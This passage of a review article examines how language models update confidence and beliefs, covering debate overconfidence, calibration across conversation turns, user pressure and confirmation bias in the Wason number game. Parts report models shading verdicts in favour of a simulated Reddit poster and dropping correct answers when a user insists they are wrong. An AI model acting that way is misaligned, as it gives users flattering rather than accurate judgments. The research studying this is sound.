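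Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the idea to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They told Llama 3.1 8B to answer the same question many times, writing one letter per line, and recorded the probability of each option before every new answer. The average probabilities shifted markedly over about the first five answers and then settled.

The belief the model settled on was less accurate than its direct answer, though. When Kim and colleagues took the frequencies of the repeated answers as the model's belief, they measured 50% accuracy on CommonsenseQA, compared with 78% when the model answered once in the normal way.

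Placing a few "seed" answers in the prompt before the series largely removed the early drift. The researchers sampled each seed independently by asking the question in the normal way. With five seeds, accuracy returned to 78%.

They also trained the model to reduce the drift. During training, the model generates short series of answers, and the method compares its average prediction at one point with its average prediction up to six steps later. The later prediction is a fixed target, and training adjusts the earlier one to match it. The comparison doesn't use correct answers, so training can stabilize a mistaken belief as easily as a correct one.

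| Method, Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy, CommonsenseQA | ECE, CommonsenseQA | ECE, AI2-ARC | ECE, TinyMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 78.0% | 0.107 | 0.125 | 0.246 |
| Repeated answers, no seeds | 50.0% | 0.127 | 0.162 | 0.176 |
| Repeated answers, five seeds | 78.0% | 0.197 | 0.126 | 0.128 |
| After training, five seeds | 77.0% | 0.067 | 0.085 | 0.157 |

With five seeds, the trained model was better calibrated than the direct answers on all three benchmarks. But with a single seed, its expected calibration error (ECE) on AI2-ARC, a set of science questions, was 0.194, worse than the 0.125 for direct answers. On CommonsenseQA, seeding without training reduced drift but also made calibration worse. Kim and colleagues accept that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian beliefs but does not guarantee calibration.

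The martingale property also does not guarantee that a model ignores its own answers. Pólya's urn, a standard example in probability theory, illustrates this. An urn holds seven red balls and three blue ones. Someone draws a ball at random, then puts it back along with another of the same colour. The chance of drawing red next rises from 0.70 to 8/11 (about 0.73) after a red ball and falls to 7/11 (about 0.64) after a blue one. The average, weighted by the chances of red and blue, is still exactly 0.70, so the urn passes the martingale test at every step. In any one run, though, the early draws have a lasting influence on the mixture.

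A model that grows surer of each answer because it has just given it could behave like the urn. In each run, its confidence would harden around whatever it said first, but across many runs the rises and falls would cancel out. Averaging across runs is therefore a poor way to detect the choice-supportive bias that Kumaran and colleagues found in Gemma. Their experiment detected it because they always measured confidence in the option the model had chosen.

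### Reasoning with new data

He and colleagues studied reasoning without a search for outside evidence, and they suggest adding one in future work. In September 2026, Akke and colleagues tested something close to this with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi 2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. The models had to find good combinations of ingredients or conditions in chemistry and biology, such as the best solvent and temperature for a reaction. In each round they proposed a batch of experiments, saw the results, and reasoned about what to try next. GPT-5-mini read the reasoning from each round and estimated the probability that the model assigned to each ingredient being in the best combination.

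Here the Martingale Scores were negative at every step, even after the correction for random error. The models overreacted to the results instead of defending their first opinions. Their beliefs moved about three times as much after the first batch as after later ones. Beliefs inferred from the experiments the models chose agreed well with those inferred from their reasoning, so the finding does not depend only on how the judge read the text.

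The models' beliefs also moved too much by a second measure. For a rational reasoner, the total squared movement of beliefs should equal, on average, the fall in uncertainty. A belief that goes from 0.5 to 0.9 has a squared movement of 0.16, while its uncertainty, p × (1 − p), falls from 0.25 to 0.09, also by 0.16. If the belief then returns to 0.5, the total squared movement is 0.32, but uncertainty has not fallen. Some reversals are unavoidable, but too many mean that the reasoner is overreacting.

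Prior knowledge did not cause the overreaction. In one version of the task, the researchers replaced the chemistry with unrelated labels, such as makes of car and kinds of tree, so that the models had nothing relevant to remember. The models overreacted to a similar degree in all versions.

These findings do not contradict those of He and colleagues, because the tasks, models and kinds of evidence differed. They fit the pattern in the advice experiments, where models gave too much weight to outside information. A model may well argue towards its first opinion when it has only its own reasoning to work with, then drop that opinion too readily when data appear. The reservation about overcautious first statements applies here in reverse. If the models' initial beliefs about the chemistry were too confident, good data would correct them, and the score would be negative even if the models weighed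 the results properly.

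## Does confidence rise over a conversation or debate?

In a conversation, a model's input includes both its own earlier words and new information from outside. Only the new information should affect its confidence, so confidence should rise as informative evidence arrives but not when the model repeats itself.

The rule that nobody can expect to become more sure applies to a fixed answer, such as a model's first guess. Confidence in the model's current best guess can rise predictably, because that guess can change as evidence arrives. Suppose four cities are equally likely and a clue will eliminate two of them. The probability of any particular city will become either 0.5 or 0, so on average it stays at 0.25. But a model that always names a city the clue hasn't eliminated will go from 0.25 to 0.5 every time.

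A rise in confidence between the first turn and the fifth may be due to chance, because chatbots choose their words partly at random. The same question might get a rating of 85 one time and 90 the next. Experimenters can measure this variation by asking the question in five separate conversations and comparing the answers as if they were five turns. The model has no memory of its other answers, so any trend across them must come from chance or a fault in the measurement. Only a change larger than this is evidence that the conversation had an effect.

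### Debaters who both expect to win

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, debate six policy motions. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech. After each speech, it privately bet between 0 and 100 on its chance of winning. Each side placed its first bet before seeing the other's opening. In later rounds, it could read all the speeches from earlier rounds, but not its rival's speech from the current round.

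We can tell that the bets are too high without knowing who won each debate. One side wins and the other loses, so their chances must add up to 100%, and accurate bets must average 50 over many debates. This was useful because Prasad and Nguyen had no reliable way to determine the winners. Their AI judges often disagreed with one another and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate. The side opposing the motion also won about 70% of the time, so an opposing debater could reasonably have bet 70, but then the proposer should have bet 30.

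The experiment had four versions, with 60 debates in each. The table shows the average bets.

| Opponent | After opening | After rebuttal | After final speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 |
| A copy of the same model, described as equally capable | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 |
| A copy, with the chance of winning stated as exactly 50% | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 |
| A copy that could see the bets | 63.5 | 69.4 | 74.2 |

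By the end of the debates between different models, the two sides' bets added up to about 167 on average. Both sides claimed at least a 75% chance of winning in 61.7% of these debates. In the private debates between copies, this happened in 35.0% of debates when the prompt did not state the odds. It never happened when the prompt stated them.

In a single debate, both sides can reasonably expect to win, because each has read its own latest speech but not its rival's. Two poker players with good hands are in the same position, since neither can see the other's cards. Prasad and Nguyen therefore go too far when they call these joint claims a logical impossibility. The error shows up in the average estimate across both sides of many debates, which would be 50% if the debaters were accurate.

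When a model placed its last bet, it had read three of its own speeches but only two of its rival's. It could have allowed for the missing speech, so this gap does not justify the rise in confidence either. The models may have put too much weight on the case they had just written. Asking for bets only after both sides' speeches were visible would show how much this contributed to the rise.

When models were told that their chance of winning was 50%, their opening bets were no longer overconfident on average, but their average confidence still rose to 57.1. Opening bets varied by model, with o3-mini always betting 50 and Gemini 2.0 Flash averaging only 36. Some of the rise could therefore come from models that started below 50 moving up to the stated figure. But if all of those models had moved up to 50 and the others had not changed, the average would have reached only about 52.

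Bluffing is an unlikely explanation, because public and private bets were similar. People also overrate their chances in debates. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which college debaters gave themselves a 65% chance of winning on average, close to the models' 64.1% against copies of themselves. The debaters' estimates varied much more, with a standard deviation of 35 points compared with 15 for the models. This comparison does not show whether people also become more confident as a debate goes on.

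Asking a model to think about why its opponent might win reduced the rise in its confidence to about 3 points (from 67.0 to 70.1). When a model debated a copy of itself but was told that its opponent was highly skilled, its confidence still rose 6.7 points. The first prompt seems more effective than the general request to think critically in the reasoning experiments, though those experiments did not ask models about their chance of winning.

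The rise in these bets resembles confirmation bias, but the experimenters had assigned the models their positions. When a model debated a copy of itself, confidence rose on both sides of the motion, so the model's prior opinion can't explain the result.

### Elaborating without an opponent

Models in a debate may become more confident because they are trying to beat an opponent, or because they write a lot of text in support of one position. If the writing alone is enough, confidence should also rise when a model elaborates on an ordinary answer. Harshavardhan (2026) tested this in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. After answering a question, each model received four follow-ups that added no evidence, such as "Can you elaborate on that in more detail?" In the control condition, each model answered the original question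 five times in separate conversations.

This single-author preprint predicted that confidence would rise as the models elaborated, but none of them showed a significant rise.

| Model | Change over the conversation | Change on open-ended questions only | Change over independent repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.032 | −0.094 | −0.004 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.007 | +0.026 | −0.006 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.001 | +0.004 | +0.002 |

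Claude's drop in confidence was statistically significant (p = 0.029) and differed from the change in the control condition (p = 0.036). But the evidence is weak. Harshavardhan prepared 150 questions but, to save money, used only 15 per model in the conversations (five factual, five technical and five open-ended). Claude's drop came almost entirely from the open-ended questions, where its confidence fell from about 87% to 78%. The overall drop would also not be significant after a standard correction for testing three models.

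The small changes in the other models are not good evidence that confidence is stable. Confidence on factual and technical questions was already about 98% to 100%, so it had almost no room to rise.

The follow-ups may not have been neutral, either. One asked what the model was "most and least confident about", which invites it to look for weaknesses. Harshavardhan describes this prompt as the source of the confidence ratings, but it appeared only once in each conversation, so it is unclear how he obtained ratings at both the first and fifth turns.

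The statistics for Gemini also differ within the preprint. The abstract reports t(14) = 0.38 and p = 0.710, while the main text and appendix report t(14) = 1.47 and p = 0.164. The abstract probably gives the effect size, d, in place of the test statistic, t, along with a p-value calculated from that wrong number. Here d equals t divided by the square root of the number of questions, and 1.47/√15 is 0.38. Gemini's change is not significant in either version.

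Harshavardhan argues that elaboration also prevents models from becoming better calibrated. The main evidence is that Gemini's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.327 to 0.005 between the first and second independent repetitions, but was about the same at the end of the conversation as at the start. The fall probably comes from the scoring, since answers to the open-ended questions were marked right or wrong even though those questions had no single correct answer. It can't be learning, because the model had no memory of the first repetition. Harshavardhan also claims that Gemini's ECE stayed flat during the conversation, but it went from 0.331 to 0.199, 0.332, 0.066 and 0.333, which is too unstable to show a gradual change.

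### Clues and empty turns

A model might become more confident during a conversation because it has gained information, or just because the conversation has gone on longer. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, tried to separate these effects with two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two of Qwen2.5. In one game, the models received clues about a city, such as its continent and climate, and guessed after each clue. Another game used clues from twenty questions. The researchers fixed the clues in advance, so the models' guesses could not affect later clues.

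They used Kendall's τ to measure how consistently confidence rose. τ compares every pair of turns in a conversation, subtracts the number of falls from the number of rises, and divides by the number of pairs. If confidence goes from 0.3 to 0.5 to 0.4 to 0.8, it rises in five of the six pairs and falls in one, so τ is 4/6, or 0.67. A τ of 1 means confidence rose from each turn to the next.

Confidence can rise consistently and still be much too high, so they also used a version of ECE called InfoECE, which groups answers by how far through the conversation they came rather than by confidence. Suppose a model's average confidence is 0.8 in the first half of the conversation and 0.9 in the second, while its accuracy is 0.2 and then 0.6. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.6 and 0.3, which average to an InfoECE of 0.45.

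Stated percentages sometimes scored badly on both measures. In the city game, Llama 3.1 70B was right only 19% of the time, and its stated percentages had an InfoECE of 0.66 and a τ of 0.17. A different prompt asked whether the clues so far were sufficient to show that the guess was the only correct answer, and the model's probability of "yes" had an InfoECE of 0.05 and a τ of 0.82. This prompt suits the game unusually well because the researchers kept only conversations that eventually narrowed the possibilities to one city. It worked less well in other cases, such as the twenty-questions game with Qwen2.5 72B, where the InfoECE was 0.46.

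Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested the effect of conversation length by replacing the latest clue with an empty turn that only confirmed that a hint was valid. Across 40 combinations of model, game and confidence measure, a real clue significantly changed confidence in 27 cases and an empty turn did so in 18. Empty turns raised confidence in some cases and lowered it in others, so length had no consistent effect.

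Some individual models, though, became more or less confident after an empty turn. When Llama 3.1 8B judged whether its guess in the city game was true, its confidence rose by 12 percentage points after an empty turn, compared with 10 after a real clue. The 70-billion-parameter version raised its probability that the clues were sufficient from 14% to 28% after a real clue but lowered it to 3% after an empty turn. Zhang, Yang and colleagues treat such falls as evidence that the measure tracks information. An ideal observer would not have changed its confidence after an empty turn, so the fall is still an error, though a less dangerous one than becoming overconfident.

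Models' confidence also depended on whether they received the clues over a conversation or in one summary, though their accuracy was about the same. In the twenty-questions game, the larger Llama's average probability that the clues were sufficient fell from 35% in a conversation to 15% with a summary, but in the city game its stated confidence rose from 81% to 88%.

### Comparing models with a Bayesian reasoner

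*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) calculated how much confidence should rise in tasks where evidence arrives one piece at a time. It tested seven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

In the simplest task, a model saw 100 flips of a biased coin and predicted the next flip after each one. The probability it gave to heads served as its estimate of the coin's bias. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the Bayesian estimate after n flips with h heads is

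(h + 1) / (n + 2).

For example, eight heads in ten flips gives 9/12, or 0.75. The models usually moved in the right direction, but smaller ones often stayed too close to 0.5, and larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 1.

The wording of the question may partly explain the larger models' mistake. Someone who must predict the next flip of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time should answer heads every time. A model that has learned to give the best answer could therefore put nearly all its probability on "heads" without overestimating how often the coin lands heads. Asking for the coin's bias directly would avoid this problem.

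In another task, models had to work out which of four types of film viewer had given a series of ratings, then predict the viewer's rating of another film. The researchers measured how far the models' probabilities were from the Bayesian ones on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The largest Llama was closer to the Bayesian probabilities than the smallest on the viewer's type (0.45 against 0.61), but further from them on the predicted rating (0.53 against 0.28). Some distance was inevitable because the models saw only each type's average ratings, while the Bayesian calculation used the full distributions.

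These results concern older open models, but more recent work suggests that the problem persists. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested models from several families and release years and found that their beliefs diverged from Bayesian beliefs after only a few pieces of evidence. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' updates were roughly Bayesian early in strategic games but became less so, and smaller, as the games went on. Becoming less responsive to evidence is different from becoming more confident, though either can leave a model overconfident in an early belief.

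A comparison with Bayes' rule also needs a starting probability. If the experimenter chooses it, a model that updates correctly from a different one will look biased. *BASIL* (2025) avoids this by first asking the model for its own probability and calculating the correct update from that.

### Pressure from a user

Users often hope for a particular answer, which can affect how a model interprets the evidence. Samanta and colleagues tested this with 100 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Models received each story in parts, either as a neutral account or in conversation with a simulated version of the poster.

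In conversation, the models gave a lower probability that the poster was at fault. The difference was largest early, before most of the damaging facts had appeared, and it shrank in the larger models as those facts appeared. By the end, the conversation had made judgments less accurate when the poster was at fault and more accurate when the poster was not. For most models, these effects roughly cancelled out, so the overall error hides the bias.

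This bias appeared both when the simulated posters made their case more forcefully and when they blamed themselves, with no significant difference in the final verdict. The models' own replies may have contributed. When posters blamed themselves, models pushed back on warranted self-blame in 6% to 20% of turns, and that reassurance stayed in the conversation. The experiment can't separate the effect of the reassurance from that of the posters' messages.

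Open disagreement from a user puts more direct pressure on a model. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues put factual questions to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, then tried to persuade the models to change their answers. They measured calibration with ECE@T, the ordinary ECE calculated only from the answers at turn T. Combining answers from all turns could make a model look well calibrated even if it was underconfident at first and overconfident later.

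When confidence was measured by the probabilities of the answer's tokens, Llama 3.1 8B's expected calibration error (ECE) on trivia questions rose from 0.06 at the first turn to 0.26 at the second. Averaged over several confidence measures and three sets of questions, ECE rose by about 0.10 for both Llama and Qwen2.5 7B, and by about 0.03 for Gemma 2 9B.

ECE can rise because accuracy falls, so these rises do not show that the models became more confident. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each with a confidence of 0.7, and gets 70 right. If a user then talks it out of 20 correct answers, and its confidence in the new answers is also 0.7, its ECE goes from 0 to 0.2. A similar drop in accuracy probably explains part of the result, because Llama changed many more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

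In an average of 23.7% of Llama's conversations where confidence rose, the answer changed from right to wrong. The token probabilities could have risen partly because the user's message made the new answer's words more predictable, as in the earlier tests that changed only the text before an answer.

Zhang, Li and colleagues also trained a small network to predict accuracy from the models' internal activity, which reduced Llama's second-turn ECE on trivia from 0.26 to 0.02. The internal activity therefore contained information about the reliability of the models' new answers that their token probabilities did not reflect well.

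In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) challenged four models' answers to 200 reasoning and mathematics questions with "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!". Some models abandoned correct answers while others strongly resisted, and their accuracy before the challenge did not explain the difference.

### Changing an opinion

Many conversations concern moral or political opinions, which have no agreed answer to check a model's confidence against. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their positions, gave them something to discuss or read, and then asked again.

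After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%. When the other model tried to persuade it by giving information, GPT-5 changed its position in 72.7% of cases. Reading had a smaller effect. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers to political questions after reading long texts by or about political and historical figures, and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. The models tended to move towards the politics of the text.

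These percentages measure how often models changed their answers, not how confident they were. Suppose a model rates its agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral. A count of changed answers would include a move from 70 to 30, which leaves the model's opinion no stronger than before, but would miss a move from 70 to 90, which strengthens it. Geng and colleagues collected ratings on such a scale, and GPT-5's moved an average of 29 points against its original position after debate. But those ratings measure agreement rather than confidence, since a model could be completely certain that it is neutral.

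The percentages also combine changes in opposite directions. GPT-5's net movement was only 7.2 percentage points after reading conservative texts and 1.4 after progressive ones, so some of the changes counted in the 13.5% must have cancelled each other out. A few answers might have changed even if the model had only been asked the same question twice, which is another reason to include an independent repetition control.

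Changing an opinion after reading a book isn't necessarily a mistake, because the book may contain good arguments. Geng and colleagues tested whether specific information caused the changes by removing up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each political question. In this smaller test, Grok 4 still changed 90% of its answers after reading conservative texts with 200 sentences removed. They concluded that the general framing of the texts mattered more than the relevant facts. That may be right, but the texts could be up to 80,000 words long, so many relevant arguments probably remained.

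### Role, pressure or repetition?

The adversarial role best explains why confidence rises during debates. Copies of one model became more confident of winning while defending opposite sides of the same motion, so the side each copy had to defend must have determined which side it favored. Repetition alone doesn't seem to be enough, since models that elaborated on their answers without an opponent showed no clear rise. The comparison is loose, though, because the debates used older models and measured confidence in winning, while many of the elaborated answers already had confidence close to 100% and so had little room to rise.

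Role and repetition may also combine to raise confidence. A model assigned the role of debater writes one-sided arguments, and those arguments may then increase its confidence that it is winning. This would explain why prompting it to consider its opponent's case reduced the rise so much. It would also mean that confidence could rise outside a debate if a user asked only for reasons in favour of an answer.

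Pressure from a user works differently because it often changes the model's answer. Confidence in the original answer falls, as it did when an adviser disagreed with Gemma, but the model may be just as confident in its new answer. Someone who tracks only the latest confidence rating could therefore miss the change in answer.

A better test of the debate result would give one model the same transcript as proposer, opponent and spectator. If the role alone raises confidence, each debater should favour its own side more than the spectator does. If all three agree, the rise probably comes from writing the speeches. Confidence should then also rise in a fourth condition, where the model writes a one-sided case with no opponent.

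## Do models seek and accept evidence against their own hypotheses?

In most of the studies so far, experimenters chose the evidence a model saw. A model that debugs a program or plans experiments has to choose its own evidence, so it can keep a wrong hypothesis by never running the test that would refute it. Wason's number game measures this kind of failure.

In that game, a player who sees 2-4-6 might guess "even numbers rising by two", try 8-10-12 and 20-22-24, and hear yes each time, because the hidden rule is any rising numbers. A triple that doesn't fit the guess, such as 3-4-9, would also get a yes, which would refute the guess.

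### The number game with language models

In April 2026, Jhaveri and colleagues reported results for eight language models on a version of this game. Three of them played both with and without a thinking mode, in which the model writes out reasoning before each reply, making eleven configurations in total.

Each game starts with a triple that fits four rules, one of which is the hidden rule. For example, 97-67-37 fits "all prime numbers", "contains a prime", "all positive" and "non-increasing". In each of 45 rounds, the model states its best guess at the hidden rule, proposes a triple and is told whether the triple fits the hidden rule. Each model played 80 games with each prompt.

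To score a test, the researchers had a coding model turn the latest guess into a short program, which they ran on the next triple. A triple that fits the guess counts as a confirming test, and one that doesn't counts as a contradicting test. They divided the number of contradicting tests by the number of confirming ones, counting tests only up to the first correct guess. A lower ratio means more confirmation bias on this measure. One of the researchers checked 200 of these classifications and agreed with 197.

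All the models ran more confirming tests than contradicting ones. With the ordinary prompt, the ratio of contradicting to confirming tests ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, so between 12% and 42% of tests contradicted the model's guess. Models with higher ratios tended to solve more games. Success ranged from 6% of games for Qwen3 8B without thinking to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Gemini's success rate is almost the same as that of Wason's participants, 72% of whom eventually found the rule. But the participants faced a single rule and learned when an announcement was wrong, while the models faced sixteen rules and got no feedback on their guesses, so comparing patterns within each group is safer. Among the people whose first announcement was wrong, those who got the second one right had run 0.50 contradicting tests for every confirming one, compared with 0.19 for the rest. Gemini's ratio was also higher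 in the games it solved (0.85) than in those it didn't (0.56). Two of the smaller models, Qwen3 8B and 14B in thinking mode, showed the opposite pattern.

A ratio below 1 is not necessarily a fault, for the reason Klayman and Ha gave. In the game that starts with 97-67-37, if the hidden rule is "all positive" and the model guesses "all prime numbers", no confirming test can expose the error, because all primes are positive. But if the hidden rule is "all prime numbers" and the model guesses "all positive", the confirming test 4-6-8 exposes the error at once. Jhaveri and colleagues reply that their hidden rules are generally broad, but they also include narrow ones, such as "all cube numbers" and "all end with 1". It would be fairer to judge models on whether they choose the test that best separates the rules that are still possible, which is sometimes a confirming test.

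Thinking mode also complicates the link between the ratio and success. All three Qwen3 models solved more games with thinking on, but their ratios fell, so the improvement did not come from a greater tendency to run contradicting tests. The 32-billion-parameter version went from solving 33% of games to 41%, while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

### Remedies from human experiments

Jhaveri and colleagues wrote prompts based on two methods that psychologists have found help people at this game. With the "think in opposites" prompt, the model picks a feature of the example and tries a triple that is opposite in that respect. For instance, because 2-4-6 rises, the model might try 6-4-2. With the "dual goal" prompt, the model has to find two rules, one for triples called DAX and one for all the others, called MED. The feedback is then "DAX" or "MED" instead of yes or no, so a triple that breaks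 the original rule becomes an example of the other rule the model has to find.

The table shows the results for the opposites prompt. The ratio is the number of contradicting tests per confirming test.

| Model | Solved, ordinary prompt | Ratio | Solved, opposites prompt | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 6% | 0.35 | 6% | 0.30 |
| Qwen3 14B | 23% | 0.72 | 29% | 0.90 |
| Qwen3 32B | 33% | 0.50 | 36% | 0.63 |
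| Llama 3.3 70B | 21% | 0.37 | 38% | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 0.25 | 16% | 0.17 |
| Qwen3 8B, thinking | 21% | 0.15 | 36% | 0.35 |
| Qwen3 14B, thinking | 34% | 0.19 | 48% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 32B, thinking | 41% | 0.14 | 61% | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, thinking | 35% | 0.32 | 46% | 0.48 |
| QwQ-32B, thinking | 50% | 0.36 | 59% | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 73% | 0.66 | 78% | 0.75 |

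Jhaveri and colleagues report that the prompts raised average success from 42% to 56%, but those figures match only the six runs with thinking, averaged over both prompts. Without thinking, average success rose from 19% to 25% with the opposites prompt and fell to 13% with the dual-goal prompt. Across all eleven runs, average success rose from about 32% to 39%.

In the models without thinking, the opposites prompt improved success without significantly changing the ratio, so it may help for reasons mostly unrelated to confirmation bias. The prompt tells the model to work out which features of a triple matter, which is useful for inventing better rules as well as for testing them.

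### Too few tests, or too few ideas?

With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4o solved nine of its 80 games, each with its first guess, before it had tested anything. In the other 71 games, it never found the rule despite 45 rounds of feedback. More tests that contradicted its guesses would not have helped much if GPT-4o couldn't think of the right rule or use the answers.

Another experiment suggests this is a large part of the problem. Jhaveri and colleagues gave the three Qwen3 models, in thinking mode, a list of candidate rules and told them each was equally likely. With only four tests, the models found the rule in 69% to 79% of games, compared with 21% to 41% when they had 45 tests but no list. Some of that is luck, since each starting triple had twelve possible rules and five different random guesses would include the right one 42% of the time. Even so, the models did far better when they didn't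 have to invent the rule.

The opposites prompt then made little difference to success. It raised the ratio for Qwen3 14B from 0.87 to 1.91, but success stayed at 79%. The ratio still correlated modestly with success (0.34), so the choice of tests probably matters a little. Jhaveri and colleagues suspect that the game had become too easy for good testing to make a visible difference.

Models can also misread what the game requires. In a check of a tenth of the games, thinking models broke the required format on 36% to 47% of turns, most often by stating a rule when the prompt asked for a triple. The researchers asked again when this happened, and found no strong link between these failures and the results. The stated guesses are also somewhat unstable. When Qwen3 8B stated its guess again from the same point in a game, the new guess agreed with the original 82% of the time, so some tests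 that look confirming may not have been aimed at the hypothesis the model had stated.

The results could also understate confirmation bias because the game is so well known. Wason's experiment is a standard example in psychology, and a model trained on accounts of it may have learned to try triples that don't fit its guess. Jhaveri and colleagues used new rules and starting triples, which makes the answer hard to recall, but they kept much of Wason's wording. If some models recognised the game, they may search more narrowly on a task that nobody has written about.

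### Training the habit into a model

A prompt helps only while it is in the conversation, so Jhaveri and colleagues also tried to make its effect permanent through distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's output. They recorded the tests and reasoning that a Qwen3 model produced under the opposites prompt, then trained a model to produce the same text under the ordinary prompt. The rules in the training games differed from those in the final evaluation.

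After Qwen3 32B was trained on its own output, the share of games it solved rose from 41% to 64%, and its ratio rose from 0.14 to 0.33. The 8-billion-parameter version improved from 21% to 35%, just short of statistical significance. It reached 59% when it was trained to imitate the larger model instead, and 44% when the larger model it imitated had played with the ordinary prompt. More than half of the gain from 21% to 59% therefore came from imitating a stronger model.

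The researchers then tried the trained models on the Blicket test, which developmental psychologists designed to study causal reasoning in children. A player places objects on a machine and has to work out which of them, the "blickets", turn it on and by what rule. For example, any one blicket may be enough, or the machine may need them all. Training on the number game raised Qwen3 32B's success rate from 57% to 77%, but the 8-billion-parameter version barely improved, from 32% to 34%.

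On competition mathematics, the smaller model benefited more from training. Each model attempted a problem and, if its answer was wrong, was told so and tried again up to five times. Training raised the share of AIME 2025 problems that the 8-billion-parameter model eventually solved from 33% to 60%, and the share on a similar benchmark from 30% to 40%. The larger model's gains were small and not significant.

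Jhaveri and colleagues take this as a sign that the habit of seeking counterevidence carries over to mathematics. But the models didn't have to seek any, because the experimenters told them that their answers were wrong. The training may have made the small model readier to start over, or better at long exchanges in general. Training a model of the same size on ordinary number-game moves and giving it the same problems would help distinguish these explanations.

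### Resisting evidence that someone else supplies

A model that rarely looks for counterevidence might still accept it when someone provides it. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, August 2026) tested this with defeasible reasoning, in which conclusions hold by default until an exception appears. For example, if heavy blocks are normally on the table and block A is heavy, then block A is presumably on the table. A good reasoner withdraws that conclusion when told that block A is an exception.

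Their program generates conversations that begin with some general rules and a hypothesis, then add one fact at a time. After each fact, the model says whether the information so far supports the hypothesis, answering yes, no or unknown. The program works out the correct answer from the logical structure. In the "default reasoning" conversations, the conclusion depends on a chain of general rules. In the "inheritance reasoning" conversations, members of a category inherit its properties unless something blocks the inheritance. The 900 conversations use invented names such as "Kitylu" so that models can't rely on remembered facts.

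The measure of confirmation bias uses only turns where the model has just answered yes. It is the model's accuracy after a fact that supports the hypothesis minus its accuracy after a fact that defeats it.

| Model | Default: accuracy after support | Default: accuracy after defeat | Default: gap | Inheritance: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97% | 4% | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 87% | 20% | 0.67 | 0.00 |
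| Qwen3 32B | 98% | 31% | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 98% | 38% | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70% | 15% | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 55% | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99% | 91% | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 95% | 87% | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 32B, thinking | 88% | 87% | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Gemma 4 26B (mixture of experts) | 95% | 96% | −0.01 | 0.31 |

The gap was statistically significant in 17 of the 19 combinations of model and reasoning type that Sadhu and colleagues could test. One of those 17 gaps, for Qwen3 32B with thinking, was only 0.01, which is too small to matter.

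These models reacted too little to contrary evidence, whereas Gemma 3 and GPT-4o gave far too much weight to an adviser who disagreed with them. The adviser stated the rival answer, while in this task the model has to work out what a new fact implies.

The gap also can't distinguish confirmation bias from a tendency to repeat the previous answer. A model that has just answered yes normally only needs to repeat that answer after a supporting fact, but has to change it after a defeating one. A model that always repeated itself would therefore have a gap close to 1, even if it had no preference for evidence that supports its answer. Turns where the model has answered no and a new fact restores the hypothesis could help separate the two, but the categories that Sadhu and colleagues analysed don't include them.

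Some of the errors look more like poor reasoning than a tendency to stick with a belief. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap on inheritance problems, 0.48, which suggests that it resists revising its answers. But in the easier branching inheritance problems, it also wrongly changed its answer after 36% of the facts that were irrelevant to the hypothesis. It seems to have had trouble telling which facts mattered.

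### Recognising the evidence but keeping the conclusion

In default reasoning, Sadhu and colleagues also asked models whether each new fact strengthened the hypothesis, weakened it or had no effect. GPT-5-mini correctly identified 95% of the facts that weakened the hypothesis, but gave the right answer about the hypothesis after only 20% of them. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 85% and 15%. Sadhu and colleagues call this a "know-but-don't-output" pattern and conclude that these models understand the facts but fail to revise their beliefs.

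They qualify this after reversing the order of the questions. In the original order, a model gave its verdict before labelling the fact, so the label could simply follow from the verdict. When the label came first, labelling accuracy fell in five of the six models they retested. For Gemma 4 31B, it dropped from 97% to 26%. They did not retest GPT-5-mini or Llama 3.1 70B, the models with the most striking mismatch.

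After the change of order, the gap stayed about the same for Gemma 4 31B and grew in the other five models. The mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4, which had shown no bias on default reasoning, now had a gap of 0.26.

The mismatch could also arise because the model misreads the task. In ordinary English, evidence can weaken a claim without overturning it, as when one of five witnesses changes their story. A model that understands "weaken" this way can say, without contradicting itself, that a fact weakens the hypothesis and that the information as a whole still supports it. In these puzzles a single exception usually refutes the hypothesis, but the instructions do not say that a weakening fact should change the answer.

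### Does thinking help?

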